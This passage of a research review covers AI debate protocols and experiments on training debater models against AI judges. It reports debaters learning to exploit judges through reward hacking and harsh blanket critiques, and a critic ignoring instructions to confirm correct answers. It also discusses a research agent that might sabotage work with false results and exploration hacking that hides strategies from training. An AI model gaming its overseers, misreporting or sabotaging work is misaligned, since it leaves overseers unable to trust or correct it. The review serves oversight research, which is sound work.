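The check in the third column picks at random from the studies or steps that Alice relies on. If her claim about the 66 studies is false, at least 17 of them must be wrong, so Bob soon finds one even if he doesn't know where to look. Stability also helps an honest Alice, because if Bob wrongly rejects her conclusion, he must be noticeably wrong about some of its parts. Because the stakes rise, she can win back more from those errors than she lost in earlier rounds.

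Breaking a fragile argument into smaller pieces doesn't make it stable. If Alice repeatedly halves the 100 steps, each division has a ρ of only 2, but these multiply to 128 over seven levels. By contrast, an argument in which each claim rests on three pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough, has a ρ of 1.5 at each level if all three hold. After seven levels it rests on 2,187 items, but its ρ is only about 17.

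Stability is most plausible when a conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence, as in much of medicine. It fails when the conclusion depends on every step, as in a mathematical proof, a contract where a misplaced comma can cost millions, or a program where one bad line causes a crash. In the café case, the plumber's theory is fragile if it requires a frost, a weak joint and a pressure surge on the same night.

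If Alice's only good argument is fragile, she loses even though she is right. This tradeoff is deliberate, because it lets the protocol reject false arguments that look the same. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends precisely on many rough human judgments.

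Barnes and Christiano were less hopeful in 2020 because they believed that many important decisions can't be justified with arguments that are small or robust enough. This is probably the most important disagreement about these protocols, and nobody seems to have measured how many real arguments are stable. Stability is also difficult to define. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper defined it in a way that caused an error in the main theorem, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error.

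*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice breaks her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random to examine next, with the odds weighted by how much the conclusion depends on each part. He never has to judge whether a part is true.

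In the example with three pieces of evidence, a false claim needs at least two false pieces at every level. Bob therefore picks a false one two-thirds of the time, and follows the falsehood through all seven levels in about 6% of debates. Running the debate 50 times would give about a 95% chance of catching Alice. For the 100-step argument, the same chance would require about 380 debates, which is more work than checking every step.

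This protocol works on every individual question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. It also makes honesty each side's best strategy, whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only for verdicts can do fundamentally better. Cleverer protocols of this kind will therefore not be enough for fragile arguments.

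### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure how much of a debate the judge has to read. They count bits, the yes-or-no symbols in which they record the debate. Suppose the question is what a circuit of about a million simple logic gates will output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate he means and three more for its two inputs and its claimed output. For a circuit a thousand times larger, she would read about ten more bits.

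They prove that the judge needs to read only about this little to decide any problem that debate can efficiently decide, and that this amount can't be reduced much. For example, if the answer depends on all of a million input bits, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits.

In courts, AI-written filings take up the judge's reading time, but in this model reading takes the least effort. Bob does most of the work, because he has to find one bad gate among a million. The proofs show that human time need not be the main limit on debate if the debaters can find the flaws. They don't solve the problem of hidden flaws, because they assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

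### A first attempt at training

The AI debates whose accuracy has been measured used questions that a short exchange could settle, so they provide little evidence about hidden flaws. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate directly, using reinforcement learning to train language models to play it. The models did not learn the honest strategies the theory describes. Some learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that conveyed no information.

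This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that honest play is an equilibrium but not that training will reach it. The theorem also assumes that Bob adapts fully to whatever Alice does, and a small model in a short training run may not. But debate is meant for training AI, so an equilibrium that ordinary training can't reach has little practical value. The protocol by Li and colleagues may be easier to train because Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on Alice's.

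### What equal computing power guarantees

Irving and colleagues thought the debaters should be about equally strong, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that the other couldn't refute. Using two copies of one model achieves this. But a debater can easily hide a flaw in an argument that no one, including that debater, could feasibly find. Two equally strong debaters can then both know that the argument is false and still be unable to show the judge why.

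Some of the later protocols don't need equality. If Alice has to write out every step, an honest Bob can beat her even if she is far more powerful. If her argument is stable, he needs to understand only its structure. In prover-estimator debate, exact equality would not quite be enough, because the proof relies on Bob having somewhat more computing power than Alice. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods with a single prover, so there are no opponents to make equal.

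None of these guarantees covers a judge who gets the last step wrong. The proofs allow for random disagreement between people but otherwise treat human judgment as the standard of truth, so the debaters can't correct an error that most people share.

Suppose the plumber's AI produces an engineering report that blames the old pipe, and the argument works only if all 100 of its estimates are right. The café owner's copy of the same AI concludes from the water-meter readings that the report must be wrong, but it can't find the bad estimate. Giving both of them a better AI might not change that. The judge could help her more by asking the plumber whether his conclusion would still hold if a few of the estimates were wrong, and by counting it against him if it wouldn't.

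## Training both debaters against the same judge

In most of the AI debates described so far, researchers took finished models and had them argue. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Wells, Velja and colleagues suspect that many AI safety researchers overlook this (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026). Unlike finished models, debaters in training change after every batch of verdicts, so both learn what persuades this particular judge.

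Suppose one judge heard every flood case in town for twenty years, and the lawyers learned only who had won. If meter readings persuaded her, both sides would get better at finding them. If she also disliked witnesses who hesitate, both sides would learn to rehearse their witnesses until they stopped hesitating.

The purpose is different too, because a company would mostly use the trained model's answers without holding a debate about each one. The main goal is therefore to make those answers more accurate. The judge's accuracy matters because the verdicts determine what the model learns.

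### From question to reward to update

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both debaters, Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each. Alice reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes out a solution with a final answer. Bob reads the problem and the solution, but not Alice's private reasoning, and writes a short critique. A smaller model acts as judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct, since its verdict can vary. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.

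The training program then has the model write several versions of one turn, such as four critiques of the same solution, and gets a verdict on each. Suppose the critiques receive rewards of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A common method, which Wells and colleagues used, compares each reward with the average, here 0.25. The update makes the model more likely to write critiques like the one that received 0.5 and less likely to write critiques like the one that received 0. About half of each batch trains the model as Alice and half trains it as Bob. The judge never changes, and the correct answer has no effect on the rewards.

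A critique earns the same 0.5 whether it exposed a real mistake or just impressed the judge. This makes reward hacking possible, where a model learns to exploit systematic errors in its reward, so the reward rises while the work it is supposed to measure stops improving or gets worse. The risk also exists outside debate. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training a model against its own verdicts, with no reference answer, fails because those verdicts don't reliably indicate correctness.

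### An early gain with hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories. As in earlier experiments, the judge saw only the arguments and verified quotations. They first trained the model on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself, writing two versions of each speech, and they trained it to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side at the end. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo with extra training on human verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

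Training the model by having it debate itself raised its estimated win rate against other versions from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small but highly significant gain, even though the researchers rewarded the debaters only for winning. When the researchers trained consultants instead, the judge went from believing them 36% of the time to about half the time, but its accuracy showed no clear trend.

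The researchers also gave the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers but never saw each other's arguments. The table averages accuracy over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two opposing consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap in accuracy between a lone consultant and a debate therefore came from hearing a case for each side. Replies seem to have added little, since verdicts were just as accurate in one-turn debates, where nobody could reply.

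Training with an opponent changed what the model learned. By the end, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely statistically significant. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned more about the weaknesses of the judge they trained with, while the debaters had learned to argue in ways that also worked on GPT-4o.

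This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the kind of task where debate had already worked best. The researchers also assigned each debater an answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether training would lead a model to choose true answers more often.

### More accurate solutions, less accurate verdicts

Wells and colleagues let the model choose its own answer. One copy of Qwen3-30B proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another copy criticized it, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B acted as judge. For comparison, they trained a model with no critic, which they expected to do worst, and another directly on the correct answers, which they expected to do best.

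The share of correct solutions rose in every run. With the weak judge, the two versions of debate scored between the two comparison methods, as the researchers had hoped. With a second copy of Qwen3-30B as judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge was already nearly always right.

But in the longer version of the debate, with a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic, the weak judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The same happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly.

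Solutions improved while verdicts got worse, and an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct. Early on, the judge accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the wrong ones, so it is right 84% of the time. Later, it accepts only 20% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones, so it is right 35% of the time. A correct solution still earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the proposer still has an incentive to be correct. That incentive would disappear if the judge rejected everything.

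Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic more for getting a solution rejected, even when the solution is right, and give the critic the last word. They present the results as an illustration, because they plotted runs from only one random seed and had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the model without a critic.

### Training that stays on course

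Kenton and colleagues used a stronger model and harder problems. The debaters were versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The baseline was the same training without Bob, which is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward.

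Without Bob, the model's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained material meant to sway the judge, and the judge's checks had become shorter and more superficial. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge stayed about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones.

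Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, 4.7 points above ordinary AI feedback. Debate closed 2.1 points of that gap, or 45%. These figures come from four debate runs, three runs without a critic and one run with correct answers. The researchers put the chance that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

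The stability is more useful than the two extra points. Debate training needed more steps to reach its peak, but a developer who trains past the peak loses little. On questions without an answer key, the developer can't directly see when accuracy starts to fall. Without a critic, the developer would see the reward rising and could think training was still going well.

These benefits depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, and he soon won almost every debate because the judge favored long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Alice and Bob were the same model with the same amount of practice, but they were not equally persuasive, because Alice had to solve the problem and Bob only had to create doubt. The limit restored the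 balance, but it can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

The reward also overrode the researchers' instructions. They had told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but late in training he rarely did, because agreeing lowered his reward. In another test, they told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, but training still raised her accuracy to about the usual peak. This is only mild evidence about models with bad aims, since an instruction is easier to overcome than a learned goal.

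The critic in these debates also had the last word, so this alone can't explain why Wells and colleagues saw so much more exploitation. The word limit and the stronger judge are more likely reasons. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob relied heavily on bluffing. With this weaker judge, letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge, though the reply did not improve her accuracy with the normal judge itself.

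### What an opponent can correct

The argument for competition is that a debater who exploits the judge gives the opponent something to expose. If Alice hides a gap in her reasoning behind confident language, Bob earns more reward by pointing out the gap. Some tricks also cancel out. If a judge favors confident speakers whatever they say, both debaters learn to sound confident, and neither gains an advantage.

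*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* supports part of this argument. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters. They had each model write several versions and kept those that did best with the judge, without retraining the models. Where this selection led to exploitation, extra rounds of debate reduced it. But improving only the proposer, against a fixed critic, worked about as well as improving both sides.

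In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, by contrast, training against a fixed critic did no better than training without one. The methods may explain the difference. Picking the best of several versions finds only tricks that the model might already have used, and a fixed critic may detect those. Thousands of training updates can lead the proposer to tricks that it would almost never have produced before, so it may be necessary to keep training the critic too.

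An opponent who recognizes a mistake still has to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training Bob with the correct answers while Alice stayed fixed. Bob learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when he was rewarded for getting the judge to the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for him to learn from, or too hard to change.

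Some errors also favor one answer, so they don't cancel out when both debaters learn about them. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. If a judge believes cold weather causes most burst pipes, the debater who blames frost gains from that belief. The opponent may know the judge is mistaken but be unable to change her mind. More training for both debaters then polishes the frost argument without making the opponent more believable.

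### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose two judges train debaters on cases of winter flooding that were all caused by loose valves. The first judge makes random mistakes and blames the valve 60% of the time. The second tends to blame frost and picks the valve 40% of the time. The table shows the chance that "frost" has won more debates than "valve" so far. A lead for frost would teach the debaters to blame frost.

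| Debates so far | Judge with random errors | Judge who favors frost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 63% |
| 100 | 2% | 97% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

Over a long training run, the first judge's errors average out, although they slow the learning. With the second judge, debaters learn the wrong answer more reliably the longer training lasts. For example, the first judge might be right 60% of the time on every subject, while the second is right 97% of the time overall but makes all her errors about winter floods, which make up a twentieth of her cases. The second would still be the worse teacher about winter floods. A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what debaters will learn from her.

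The debaters can make this worse if they influence which questions reach the judge. In the protocols for long arguments, they break a claim into parts and the judge decides only the last one. Geoffrey Irving warns in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) that trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions where people are usually wrong. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions and a debater can choose among 200 possible final questions. If the errors are independent, there is an 87% chance that the judge gets at least one of them wrong.

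His proposed partial remedy lets Bob overrule the judge on a small share of all possible questions, such as 1%. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, no matter which questions they affect. The guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It also depends on which set of questions the 1% is measured over, because the error rate on ordinary questions may not predict the rate on questions that trained debaters produce. A commenter on Irving's post asks how anyone could measure the error rate on questions without known answers. The post doesn't settle this, though teams of experts with more time could check some of the judge's answers.

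Voudouris and colleagues suggest using juries of varied judges, whose errors are less likely to favor the same side. The experiments on panels of judges partly support this, though none trained debaters against a panel. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic human error, and even varied judges may share these weaknesses.

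### A safety case that depends on training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate training to make an AI system safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data center that has no outside connection and that the company regularly resets.

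The argument has four main claims: training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can, a model that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases, further training during use keeps that share small, and the setting is safe enough to tolerate the remaining mistakes. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, and they identify the missing evidence.

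The first claim requires training to approach an equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. Kenton and colleagues tested this by pairing Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training. After about 40% of the run, neither clearly improved against the other, and they didn't cycle through the same strategies. This suggests training had settled, though possibly on strategies well short of the best ones, since accuracy stopped below the 77.3% ceiling. The safety case is also meant to cover prover-estimator debate, but in Guan and Hou's experiment, training with that protocol did not find the honest strategies.

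Buhl and colleagues also need a guarantee against exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a rewarding strategy so that training can't reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. None of these experiments tested for this. Buhl and colleagues suggest training Bob further while Alice stays fixed. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't avoiding better strategies. Kenton and colleagues did train Bob against a fixed Alice, but with different rewards, so their experiment doesn't show whether she was. The experiments also didn't test the safety case's stability assumption, that small errors in the parts of an argument don't change its conclusion.

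The claim about further training during use has better support. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, accuracy held up over many more training steps with a critic, while without one, it fell as training continued. But they trained on only one kind of problem, and an agent in use would keep encountering new kinds.

The safety case also assumes that the judge's systematic errors are small, and expects random errors to average out during training. Kenton and colleagues' results support the assumption of small systematic errors for a fairly capable judge and short critiques, but Wells and colleagues' results show that it can fail badly with a weak judge. Both groups could detect exploitation of the judge because they knew the correct answers. Buhl and colleagues propose checking human judges in trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but admit that the results may not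 carry over to research questions that nobody can yet answer.
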